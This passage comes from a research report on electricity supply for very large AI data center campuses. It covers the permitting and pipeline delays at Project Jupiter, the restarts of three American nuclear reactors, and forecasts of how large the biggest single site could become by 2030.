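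Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and old car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, equivalent to about 40 hours of downtime. For Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft chose a site with a dependable grid supply and did without on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips.

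### Project Jupiter

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, has had trouble with both its air permit and its pipeline. In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits for two gas plants, each with proposed emissions just low enough to avoid major review. One would have had 54 turbines and a capacity of about 1,677 MW, and the other would have been larger. The larger plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers offered to limit it to 248.9 tons, just under the 250-ton threshold.

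State regulators thought that limit was too close to the threshold to enforce. The developers lowered it to 245 tons for each plant, and the state said it intended to issue the permits. The state then received more than 7,000 public comments. News From The States reports that New Mexico's environment secretary, James Kenney, approved a public hearing and moved the decision from April 22 to July 21, 2026.

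On April 27 Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells would replace the turbines and diesel generators. The developers withdrew both applications and filed a new one for a single plant emitting about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Oracle later attributed the change to local air emissions. The fuel cells would also generate more electricity from the gas the pipeline can deliver. At full output and 50% efficiency, they would burn about 401,000 million Btu a day, almost exactly the 400,000 that the Green Chile lateral can carry. Turbines at 38% efficiency could have produced only about 1.9 GW from the same gas.

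#### The pipeline

The pipeline company, Transwestern, tried to use a quick federal procedure in which FERC automatically approves a small project if nobody protests. FERC's staff protested that the filing was incomplete, according to ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter*, so the commissioners now have to decide. The federal Bureau of Land Management was much faster, approving about 16 miles of the route after a 14-day review, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM Approves Green Chile Gas Pipeline for New Mexico Data Center*.

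That left only about two miles of the 18-mile route, but the state refused the route twice, according to Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. The pipeline was due in service by August 15, 2026, but the day before, Transwestern moved the date to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues think the new date is still too optimistic, because FERC would have to approve the line faster than any comparable project they know of. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough gas for the full 2.45 GW by mid-2028. New Mexico's attorney general has since called FERC's environmental review "inadequate", according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*.

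#### The second permit application

The pipeline delay also held up the air permit. An environmental group, New Energy Economy, argued that the state shouldn't hold a hearing on the plant before regulators had approved its gas supply. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the permit process in August, three weeks before the hearing. The court lifted the pause on September 17 and rejected the group's challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

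Another problem appeared in October. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) describes emails between the state and the developers about independent modeling that showed more pollution than the developers had predicted. Oracle then said it would try to cut emissions by more than 30%. Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that the developers still hadn't started building the power plant.

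Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that Oracle is considering trucked gas. Trucks could supply the first buildings while the pipeline is delayed, but the fuel cells would still need their air permit. The state was due to decide on the permit by November 23, but in early November the state and the developers asked to postpone the hearing, according to Gentin (2026) in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*. This was the first time the developers had wanted a delay, and by then they had put up buildings that had no power.

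Jupiter is therefore one of the clearest cases of a large campus waiting for electricity, though the effect on its final size may be small. Epoch AI doesn't expect the campus to have all its computers until the last quarter of 2028, some months after Holbrook and colleagues expect the full gas supply. The first buildings will start late, but the campus could still reach its planned size on time if the state grants the permit soon.

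### Fast projects and late ones

Musk's plant at Southaven went much faster, with turbines running within four months of the land purchase. It stands on a former Duke Energy site, which may already have had useful gas and grid connections. The company rented the turbines and used its own money, and the state did not require a permit, so the project avoided most of the steps that have delayed Jupiter. The campus the turbines supply still reached 1 GW about three months later than its owner had planned.

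The known delays to on-site power vary widely. Jupiter's pipeline is officially five and a half months late, and will be eight or nine months late if Holbrook and colleagues are right. Some of Meta's tents at Prometheus may wait almost two years for their gas plant. These are prominent projects that reporters and analysts follow closely, so we can't tell from them what share of all on-site projects are late or how long a typical delay is.

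## Nuclear restarts

A closed nuclear plant already has its own steam turbine and needs no gas pipeline, so it can look like a shortcut to a company that is short of power. The owners of three American reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022 are trying to start them again: Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Microsoft and Google have signed long contracts with two of them. No American owner has yet brought a reactor back after closing it for good. (Sums, ratios and intervals in this section that have no named source are this report's own.)

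### What a restart involves

When an owner permanently closes a reactor, it certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, that the reactor has stopped operating and its fuel has been removed. The license remains in effect but no longer allows the owner to run the reactor. NRC's *Regulatory Perspectives on the Potential Restart of Facilities in Decommissioning* lists three things the owner must do to restart the reactor: get the license restored, return the equipment to a safe condition, and make any upgrades that the restored license requires.

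Federal rules don't forbid a restart but contain no procedure for one, according to *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* by Moore, who leads the licensing work at Constellation, Crane's owner. A plant's owner therefore asks the NRC for an exemption that lets it withdraw its certifications, and for changes to the operating license, the emergency plan and the security plan. The NRC issues all its approvals together. At Palisades the process took 22 months, from September 2023 to July 2025.

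The condition of the equipment varies more from plant to plant. Palisades and Crane are pressurized water reactors, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes inside steam generators and boils a separate supply of water around them. Corroded tubes can leak radioactive water. Holtec, which owns Palisades, asked in February 2025 to repair tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them, and NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* dates the approval to the end of October. Holtec also needed permission to repair the reactor's lid. The NRC first expected to decide on one of the lid requests in November 2025 but didn't approve it until April 2026.

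Crane is in better shape. Its steam generators date from 2009, and inspectors found nothing abnormal in them in 2024. Constellation hasn't removed any major components, though it has to buy new main transformers.

Duane Arnold boils water in the reactor itself, so it has no steam generators to repair, but it has lost much of the equipment around the reactor. A windstorm damaged its cooling towers in August 2020. The NRC's *Draft Environmental Assessment and Draft Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) reports that the owner, NextEra, has since removed the towers, the large transformers and the lines between the plant and its switchyard. NextEra hopes to rebuild the lines along their old route. If it can't get approval, it will build a 161-kilovolt line on a new route and enlarge the switchyard.

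A restarted plant also needs capacity rights before it can sell its output as capacity in PJM's market. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

Then the owner has to rebuild the workforce. Duane Arnold had about 386 employees in 2019 and 39 in 2025. Control room operators need NRC licenses and a certified simulator to train on. Crane must also hold an emergency exercise for federal evaluators, which Moore's schedule puts in February 2027. Workers can load fuel only after the NRC has approved the license changes and the owner has withdrawn its certifications.

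### Why only three plants qualify

A restart saves time only if the reactor and other large parts are still there and usable. At many closed American plants, crews have already begun cutting up the reactor. Duane Arnold survived because NextEra had chosen to store the plant safely and put off dismantling it. According to the NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center*, full decommissioning wasn't due to start until 2075. Holtec bought Palisades to dismantle it but changed its plans shortly after removing the fuel.

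The plant must also be worth repairing. The federal government is lending NextEra up to $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold, or about $3,100 per kilowatt. That is more than the $2,500 per kilowatt for a new combined-cycle gas plant, although a reactor's fuel is much cheaper. The plant's license expires in 2034, so NextEra will need an extension to sell Google power for the full 25 years of their contract. Nuclear News' *NextEra files with NRC for potential Duane Arnold restart* (2025) quotes NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, as saying only a few plants could restart economically in the near term.

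### Where the three projects stand

| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holtec | Constellation | NextEra |
| Capacity (MW) | 805 | 835 | 615 |
| Closed | May 2022 | September 2019 | August 2020 |
| Main buyer | Two groups of rural electric cooperatives | Microsoft, for 20 years | Google, for 25 years |
| First restart date | Late 2025 | 2028 | Late 2028 |
| Present restart date | None announced | 2027 | Early 2029 |

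Palisades is the closest to running but about a year late. Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 and had to stop in September when a fuel assembly they had put in place tilted. Holtec had a special machine built to retrieve it. On October 29, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). Holtec gave no date in its own statement that day (EconoTimes, *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast*, 2026).

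Wright was too optimistic. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that on November 30 all 204 fuel assemblies were in the reactor and its lid was on, but the cooling water was still below 93°C. Holtec must finish testing the safety systems, bring the water up to operating temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise power in stages.

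Repairs are the most likely cause of the year's delay at Palisades. The main license approvals came in July 2025, early enough for a restart that year, but in February 2026 Holtec was still seeking permission to repair the lid and welds. It did not announce the end of the last major projects until July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026).

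Constellation moved Crane's planned restart from 2028 to 2027 after PJM selected the plant for an early grid review. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026, and Constellation said the work was still ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). At Palisades, 13 months passed between the main approvals and the first fuel. A similar gap after Crane's February exercise would push its restart into 2028. But Palisades spent much of that time on repairs that Crane doesn't seem to need, so a restart in late 2027 is plausible.

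Duane Arnold's restart has slipped by a few months at most, and NextEra hasn't given a reason. World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026) reports that state regulators approved the project in June 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares Duane Arnold restart progress at public hearing* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to issue its approvals before January 2028. That would leave about a year for fuel loading and tests before a restart in early 2029, which looks achievable, but a repair problem like the one at Palisades could push the restart into 2030.

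### All three plants against one campus

Together the three plants would produce 2,255 MW at full output. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin campus alone should have 2,263 MW of IT power by May 2028, or about 2,700 MW of facility power at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.2. The three reactors would cover five sixths of that, but Duane Arnold will still be closed when the campus is due to be complete, and the other two could supply 1,640 MW at most.

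The plants are also in three states, and their contracts don't reserve the electricity for any one campus. Crane will feed PJM's grid under its contract with Microsoft, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Clean Energy Site Clears Environmental Hurdle*. Microsoft pays for enough nuclear electricity to match some of what its data centers use. A Microsoft campus would still need its own grid connection.

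A restart can help indirectly where a region is short of power plants. If PJM accredited all 760 MW of Crane's capacity rights, they would cover about a ninth of the shortfall in its July 2026 auction. Alternatively, they would cover the capacity requirement added by a campus with 850 MW of facility power. The gain would be smaller if PJM was still counting capacity from the Philadelphia plant that gave up those rights. The extra capacity is available to every customer in the region rather than being directed to the largest site.

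### Selling directly to a campus next door

A restarted reactor would enlarge a particular site only if someone built a campus beside the plant, or ran a private line to it, and signed a contract for direct supply. FERC's December 2025 order on co-location makes this easier to arrange in PJM. The campus would also need backup power, because a reactor shuts down for several weeks every 18 to 24 months for refueling and sometimes stops without warning.

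Even then, the campus wouldn't be especially large. Crane's 835 MW could support 600 to 700 MW of IT power, depending on cooling, while Stargate Abilene already has 824 MW. A reactor could help power a bigger campus, but none of today's five largest sites is next to one of the three plants.

Plants that are already running offer more power. The best-known case is Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, where two reactors produce about 2.5 GW. The majority owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next door that would take power straight from the plant. Talen sold the campus to Amazon in 2024, with a contract to supply up to 960 MW. PJM asked FERC to let the campus draw 480 MW this way instead of 300 MW. Two utility companies, AEP and Exelon, objected that the campus would depend on the grid without paying a fair share of the cost, and FERC refused the request in November 2024.

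Talen and Amazon signed a new contract in June 2025 for up to 1,920 MW. They planned to move the supply onto the grid in 2026, so Amazon would pay for transmission like other customers. Talen expected to deliver the full amount by 2032, and Amazon may use some of the power elsewhere in Pennsylvania. If Amazon used all of it at one campus, that campus could run about 1.6 GW of IT equipment, more than any site has today but less than Microsoft plans in Wisconsin.

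An operating plant can therefore supply more power to a single site than any restart, without waiting for repairs. But that power was already serving other customers, so selling it directly to one site worsens the shortage in a region like PJM.

### Upgrades and new reactors

Owners can also raise the output of running reactors, with NRC permission, by installing better turbines and other equipment. In October 2026 Constellation signed a 20-year contract with Google to support 890 MW of such increases at 11 reactors in PJM. A similar Amazon contract brings the total to almost 1.1 GW, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the Google deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt if all of it pays for the upgrades.

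That price is high for new capacity, but Google avoids the wait for a new plant. The increase averages 81 MW per reactor. Owners usually do this kind of work during refueling, so the power will arrive in small steps, and some of it may well come after 2030. This power will also go into the grid.

New small reactors will add very little power by 2030. Kairos Power's Hermes 2 in Tennessee, which would supply 50 MW to the grid for Google, was targeted for 2030 when the companies announced it in 2025. TerraPower planned a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming for about the same time, and Ontario's public power company planned one of about 300 MW for the end of 2030. Oklo has promised a 75 MW plant in Idaho in late 2027 or early 2028, which would be impressive for a first-of-its-kind reactor, but the plant could meet only about 3% of the Wisconsin campus's demand. The earliest credible date for a new small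 reactor of several hundred megawatts is therefore 2030, and a delay of a year or two would be normal.

Fermi America's proposed campus at Amarillo is different because its reactors would be on site. The NRC lists a license application for four reactors. At about 1.1 GW each, they could enlarge the campus considerably, but Fermi's target for the first was 2032. The last American plant to use this design, Vogtle in Georgia, took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation of its first new unit.

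If every restart and upgrade in the Google and Amazon contracts finished before 2030, they would add less than 3.4 GW across several states. GE Vernova shipped almost as much gas turbine capacity in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Nuclear power is therefore unlikely to change the size of the largest site before 2030. The main exception would be if a company sent the output of a big existing plant to one campus, as Amazon could at Susquehanna, and then added more power from the grid or gas.

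## How large a single site could be by 2030

A campus that will hold the size record in 2030 may not exist yet, so its size has to be estimated from past growth and from how fast a developer could build one. (Projections, conversions and estimates below that have no named source are this report's own.)

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast starts with New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power in early November 2026 and doubles it every ten months, the record's growth rate since mid-2024.

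| Date | IT power with a ten-month doubling | Largest site that Epoch AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 2.4 GW | 1.5 GW (Colossus 2) |
| May 2028 | 3.6 GW | 2.3 GW (Fairwater Wisconsin) |
| December 2030 | 31 GW | No forecast |

Starting instead from the 1,246 MW that Colossus 2 had by the end of November would raise the trend figures by a fifth.

The trend's figure of 31 GW for a single campus in 2030 isn't credible. The world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 31 GW campus would cost about $1.2 trillion. Growth therefore has to fall below the trend before the end of 2030, and it may already be doing so.

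The trend gives 3.6 GW for May 2028, compared with 2.3 GW under construction. This gap could mean that growth is slowing, or that Epoch AI's data don't yet include some projects because it lists only sites where construction has started. Epoch AI thinks its data probably include the largest sites through 2028 but not beyond.

Unknown projects can explain only a little of the gap before mid-2028. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five sites that it expected to reach 1 GW in 2026. Those are now the five largest sites, so its list was a good guide to the leaders a year ahead. A campus that nobody has started would have to reach 3.6 GW in about 17 months, adding 210 MW a month. Colossus 2, one of the fastest projects so far, averaged about 60 MW a month over its first 21 months. An existing site could grow beyond its known plans, or Epoch AI could have missed a site abroad, but neither is likely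 to add a gigawatt before mid-2028.

The slowdown in the growth of the largest site's power capacity to mid-2028 is therefore probably real, though newer chips may keep the largest site's computing capacity close to its historical trend. Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could become the largest by computing capacity and thought growth was unlikely to exceed that trend through 2028.

### Projects that could be larger

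Developers have announced several power plants that could supply record-sized campuses after 2028. The largest of these is a 6.3 GW plant planned at Encinal, Texas, to which South Korea could contribute $22.3 billion (Udinmwen, 2026, *A giant Texas gas plant could draw billions from South Korea*). A campus planned on federal land in Kentucky would have 4.6 GW of its own generation (Patel, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*). Fermi America has a framework agreement for 2.6 GW of generation at its Amarillo campus, Project Matador (Pattanaik, 2026, *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*). The newest project is Argo, a 2.5 GW plant that Williams will build in Texas for an unnamed hyperscaler (Mishra, 2026, *Williams to build 2.5GW Project Argo power plant in Texas*). Williams is also building the plants for Meta's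 Prometheus campus.

The table divides each plant's capacity by 1.7 to allow for spare machines, cooling and losses.

| Project | Planned generation | IT power it could support | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encinal, Texas | 6.3 GW | 3.7 GW | Financing deal, September 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 4.6 GW | 2.7 GW | Plan announced, July 2026 |
| Matador, Texas | 2.6 GW | 1.5 GW | Framework agreement, August 2026 |
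| Argo, Texas | 2.5 GW | 1.5 GW | Final agreements with customer, December 2026 |

The Paducah plan is at least consistent with its budget, since $100 billion would pay for about 2.6 GW of IT power. Encinal is harder to judge because the plant could supply several data centers instead of one. Argo has the firmest commitment, but by itself it would support a smaller campus than Microsoft is already building in Wisconsin.

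Texas has larger proposals too. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, reports that a handful of projects would emit over 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Emitting that much would take about 25 GW of output from gas plants running all year at 40% efficiency, so the projects must average several gigawatts each. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, write that many leading developers plan Texas campuses of more than 5 GW with on-site power, but consider only a few of the proposals at that scale to be real.

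### A campus started in January 2027

Suppose a well-funded company chooses a site in January 2027. It wants either 3 GW of facility power, enough for 2.1 to 2.5 GW of IT power, or 5 GW, enough for 3.6 to 4.2 GW. The dates below combine the lead times from earlier sections and assume that steps run in parallel where the law and the equipment allow.

| Route | First few hundred MW | 3 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
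| Grid only | 2029–2030 | 2032 or later | Mid-2030s |
| Heavy-duty turbines, with slots for 2028 and 2029 | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | 2031 |
| Heavy-duty turbines, without slots | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 or later |
| Smaller machines in stages | Late 2028 | Late 2029 to late 2030 | Mid-2030 to early 2032 |

#### Grid only

In PJM, the company would spend 2027 and 2028 on studies and then wait several years for new lines and substations. It might get a first block of power earlier if the local network had room. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promised a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later moved the date to 2029 because they couldn't get transformers and breakers sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays.

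The region would also need more power plants. Under PJM's formula, a 3 GW campus requires about 2.7 GW of accredited capacity and a 5 GW campus about 4.5 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, so the 5 GW campus would take about 30% of a year's additions.

A utility that has already planned the power plants can connect a site much faster. At Hyperion, the equipment for a 1.8 GW connection should be ready two years after land clearing began. A company that found a similar utility in 2027 might get 2 GW by 2030, but a 5 GW connection that soon would be unprecedented.

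#### Heavy-duty turbines

A developer with turbine slots would still need an air permit before building the plant, and would probably get it in the first half of 2028. The gas pipeline might be ready in late 2028 or early 2029. The first turbine would run in late 2029, after 18 months of work on site. Turbines delivered by mid-2029 would be running by the end of 2030.

That is feasible for 3 GW. For 5 GW, the developer would need about a dozen of the largest turbines, equal to a quarter of GE Vernova's current yearly output, delivered within about a year and a half. The best American precedent, a 3.6 GW gas plant in Florida, was slower. It took five years from permit to completion, according to Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, which found only one other plant of similar size built in the past 25 years.

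A developer without turbine slots would get its turbines in 2031 unless it bought another buyer's slots. Holbrook and colleagues find that resold slots typically offer delivery within a couple of years. A company that assembled 3 GW of resold slots during 2027 might have its plant running in 2031, about a year after a company that already had slots.

#### Smaller machines in stages

OpenAI's Shackelford campus is a useful model for this route. By Epoch AI's dates, its first building will be fully operational 22 months after VoltaGrid ordered the engines, and the rest of the campus will then add about 120 MW of facility power a month.

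On the same schedule, a campus started in January 2027 would open its first building in November 2028, then reach 3 GW in October 2030 and 5 GW in early 2032. If the company added 240 MW a month by hiring two power suppliers and two sets of crews, the campus would reach 3 GW in November 2029 and 5 GW in July 2030. These dates are the two ends of the ranges in the table.

With Shackelford's 29% spare margin, supplying 5 GW would take about 1,500 engines of 4.25 MW each. They would burn over 0.9 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly the full capacity of the pipeline that will feed the power plants supplying Hyperion. The company could use somewhat fewer engines if it accepted more outages. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta targets only 99% availability at many of its own AI data centers, which have no backup generators.

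#### Combining the routes

A developer would probably combine several of these routes, starting with engines and adding large turbines and a grid connection later. Texas made this easier with rules that took effect in July 2026. They let a campus that brings new generation connect more load than the power lines could serve, if it accepts an enforced limit on how much it draws from the grid. A 1,000 MW campus with a 100 MW limit could start with 100 MW from the grid and grow as its generators arrived.

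A new campus could plausibly reach 5 GW of facility power by the end of 2030 only by installing smaller generators in stages, perhaps combined with some large turbines. An existing campus has a head start because it already has land, roads, crews and some power.

### Three cases for 2030

| Case | Largest site at the end of 2030 (IT power) | Doubling time from today | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
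| Slow | 2.3 GW | 57 months | Nobody finishes a bigger site than those now under construction |
| Middle | 3.5 GW | 33 months | One owner builds at Colossus 2's pace until 2030 |
| Fast | 6.7 GW | 20 months | The growth implied by current construction to 2028 continues |

In the slow case, Microsoft completes its Wisconsin campus, perhaps a year or two late, and owners then spread new capacity over more sites. The cause could be local opposition, a fall in demand for AI, or better methods for training across several campuses.

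The middle figure lies between the results of two calculations. A new campus that started in January 2027 and added 60 MW a month would have about 2.8 GW by the end of 2030. If Microsoft kept expanding its Wisconsin site at that rate after May 2028, the site would have 4.1 GW by then. Microsoft has not announced such an expansion, but Musk, Meta and Amazon could expand their own sites similarly.

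The fast case requires 8 to 9.4 GW of facility power at a single site, more than the largest American power plant can generate. The owner would have to add about 140 MW of IT power a month between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, more than twice Colossus 2's pace. It would also have to order much of the generating equipment by about the end of 2027.

The middle case looks most likely. There is perhaps a one in five chance that some site will have more than 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2030, and almost no chance that one will reach 31 GW.

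Computing capacity would grow much faster than power in every case. Even in the slow case, Stargate New Mexico should have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about three and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. A 3.5 GW site would have 10 to 16 million, depending on its mix of 2028 and 2030 chips.

### How earlier forecasts stand

Several groups forecast power needs for 2030 before any site had reached 1 GW, mostly by extending the growth in computing used to train the largest models. RAND, an American research institute, estimated in January 2025 that a single training run could need 1 GW in one place by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Two sites already have more than 1 GW, so the 2028 estimate looks sound or even cautious, although nobody has shown that either site devotes all its power to one training run. To reach 8 GW by the end of 2030, the largest site's power would have to double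 every 18 months, slightly faster than in the fast case.

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute supported by electric utilities, expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. A campus of the middle-case size would be large enough for a run at the bottom of that range, but a run at the top would need several campuses working together.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in late 2024 that the largest clusters would need about 5 GW by 2030 and would probably be spread over several campuses. It considered on-site generation the most practical way to power them. That judgment has held up well, since most of the largest new American projects now include on-site power plants.

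IFP described Microsoft and OpenAI's plans as the press reported them at the time. A Wisconsin site would open in 2026 with about 100,000 chips using a little over 100 MW, and a 5 GW supercomputer could follow as soon as 2028. The Wisconsin site had 369 MW in July 2026, over three times the reported figure. But Microsoft's largest known site for 2028 is the same campus at 2.3 GW, less than half of the planned 5 GW.

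IFP also underestimated the number of chips. It expected the largest cluster to have about a million AI chips in 2030, but Amazon's New Carlisle site probably has 1.3 million today, if its ratio of chips to power is the same as in October 2025. Each of these chips is slower than the Nvidia chips IFP had in mind.

In 2025, Bye thought there might be one 5 GW site by 2030 and that more than three such sites were highly unlikely. That still looks reasonable. If the 5 GW includes cooling and losses, it is only slightly more than the 4.2 to 4.9 GW of facility power that the middle case would need.

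### Limits other than power

#### Chips

Bye cites a median forecast from Epoch AI that manufacturers would produce 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. A 3.5 GW site would need 10% to 16% of the median. Bye considers it realistic for one company to get 20% of the supply, so a site that size would be possible, but it would hold more than half of the company's chips.

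Chips would be a bigger problem in the fast case. A 6.7 GW site would need roughly 20 to 30 million H100-equivalents, at least as many as the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The site would be feasible only if chip production exceeded the median estimate or one company got an unusually large share of the chips. A 31 GW site with chips from 2030 would need more than 140 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds the median forecast for all buyers combined.

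#### Money

At $38 billion per gigawatt, the middle case would cost about $133 billion, or $33 billion a year over four years. The four largest cloud companies each spent $28 to $55 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2024, according to Bye, and they spend more now. Any of them could probably afford one such campus, though they would have less to spend on their other sites.

The larger question is whether spending can keep growing. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would force them to borrow more, sell shares or use savings. In a later case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Money is therefore more likely to limit the largest sites in 2029 or 2030, if revenue disappoints,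 than in 2027.

#### Construction

Construction could limit the size of a new campus even if it had enough electricity. Built at Colossus 2's pace, the campus would have 2.8 GW of IT power at the end of 2030, which needs 3.4 to 4 GW of facility power. One set of engine suppliers and crews, working as fast as those at Shackelford, could supply a little over 3 GW by then. Construction and power would therefore limit the campus to similar sizes, and a developer who got electricity faster would gain little unless it also built faster.

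*Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats a Bloomberg finding that about half of the American data centers due in 2026 would be late or canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rejects that claim and recommends checking each project's filings instead. The claim groups campuses that open three months late with canceled ones, though the two have very different effects on capacity in 2030. The five large sites in Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast were all late, but none was canceled.

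#### Local opposition

Local opposition has become a serious risk. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

A company that loses a local vote can usually move to another county, so these results alone won't limit the size of the largest site. State governments matter more, and Texas matters most because many of the largest projects are there. The state paused new data center permits for about two months in the fall. When the pause began, Industrial Info Resources expected little effect on projects already under construction (*Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*).

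The next pause could last longer. Thomas reports that Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor of Texas on January 19, 2027, promised during her campaign to pause all data center permits until the state has new safeguards. A company that chose a Texas site in January 2027 would probably apply too late to avoid that pause. Thomas estimated in November that newly elected governors could pause 41% of America's planned data centers.

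But Hinojosa says she can't stop projects that already have permits. Texas has permitted about 26 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, enough for about 15 GW of IT power, and Thomas expects another 4 to 8 GW before she takes office. A company that wanted a very large site could buy or lease one with a permit. A long pause would therefore hurt small and late developers first, as the turbine shortage does.

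### Whether power is the main limit

CSIS argues that electricity is the tightest limit on American AI. American power plants have gained 172 GW of nameplate capacity since 2010, but CSIS estimates that accredited capacity has stayed flat or fallen because wind and solar have replaced coal. In the ratings CSIS uses, PJM accredits 84% of a coal plant's nameplate capacity, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. With almost no spare capacity nationally, every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region.

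AI companies have made similar complaints. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that slow and inconsistent regulation was delaying new data centers, power plants and transmission lines by years.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis agree with much of this. They expect spare accredited capacity across the country to run out by 2027, and annual additions of American data centers to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, far more than the grid could supply. But they conclude that large buyers will generate their own power. They forecast that on-site plants will supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and write that getting around the turbine shortage "proved far easier than many had feared". Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI also think that companies this rich will find a way to get the power they need.

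The disagreement is mostly about whether on-site generation can grow fast enough. SemiAnalysis expects data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029, about the world's current annual output of heavy-duty gas turbines. Makers of engines and fuel cells are expanding quickly, but the forecast will hold only if pipelines, permits and crews also grow at the same rate. CSIS notes that the United States built over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or 44 GW a year, so growth on this scale has a precedent, but turbine factories are now nearly sold out until 2031.

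A lack of power could easily keep total American AI capacity below the SemiAnalysis forecast, but it is less likely to limit the largest single site. A 5 GW campus would need about 6.5 GW of generators over two or three years, only around 5% of the on-site market that SemiAnalysis expects, and its owner could outbid nearly everyone else. A power shortage is more likely to delay a site of that size by a year or two than to prevent it. New Mexico's unpowered buildings and Meta's waiting tents are examples of such delays.

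The owner also has to want that much capacity in one place. If permits or turbines are easier to get for three 1.5 GW sites than for one 4.5 GW site, a company may build three and connect them.

### The Gulf and China

#### Abu Dhabi

The best-known plan for a very large site abroad is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42, with a first phase of 1 GW. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase should start operating before the end of 2026. That month, Epoch AI projected that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December and 2 million by January 2028, which would make it one of the world's largest.

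Iranian attacks have led the UAE to rethink where and how to build the larger project, according to a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, writes that a network of smaller, reinforced sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus, which Iran had named as a target. If the new sites are far apart and have separate power supplies, they will count as several campuses, and none is likely to have 5 GW.

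Supplying the campus with electricity would have been hard even without the war. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). An American campus of the same size would use a far smaller share of national supply, but the UAE's government can plan the power plants and the data center together. Before the attacks, this coordination made Abu Dhabi one of the more credible places for a 5 GW site, but a site of 1 to 2 GW by 2030 now seems more likely.

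#### China

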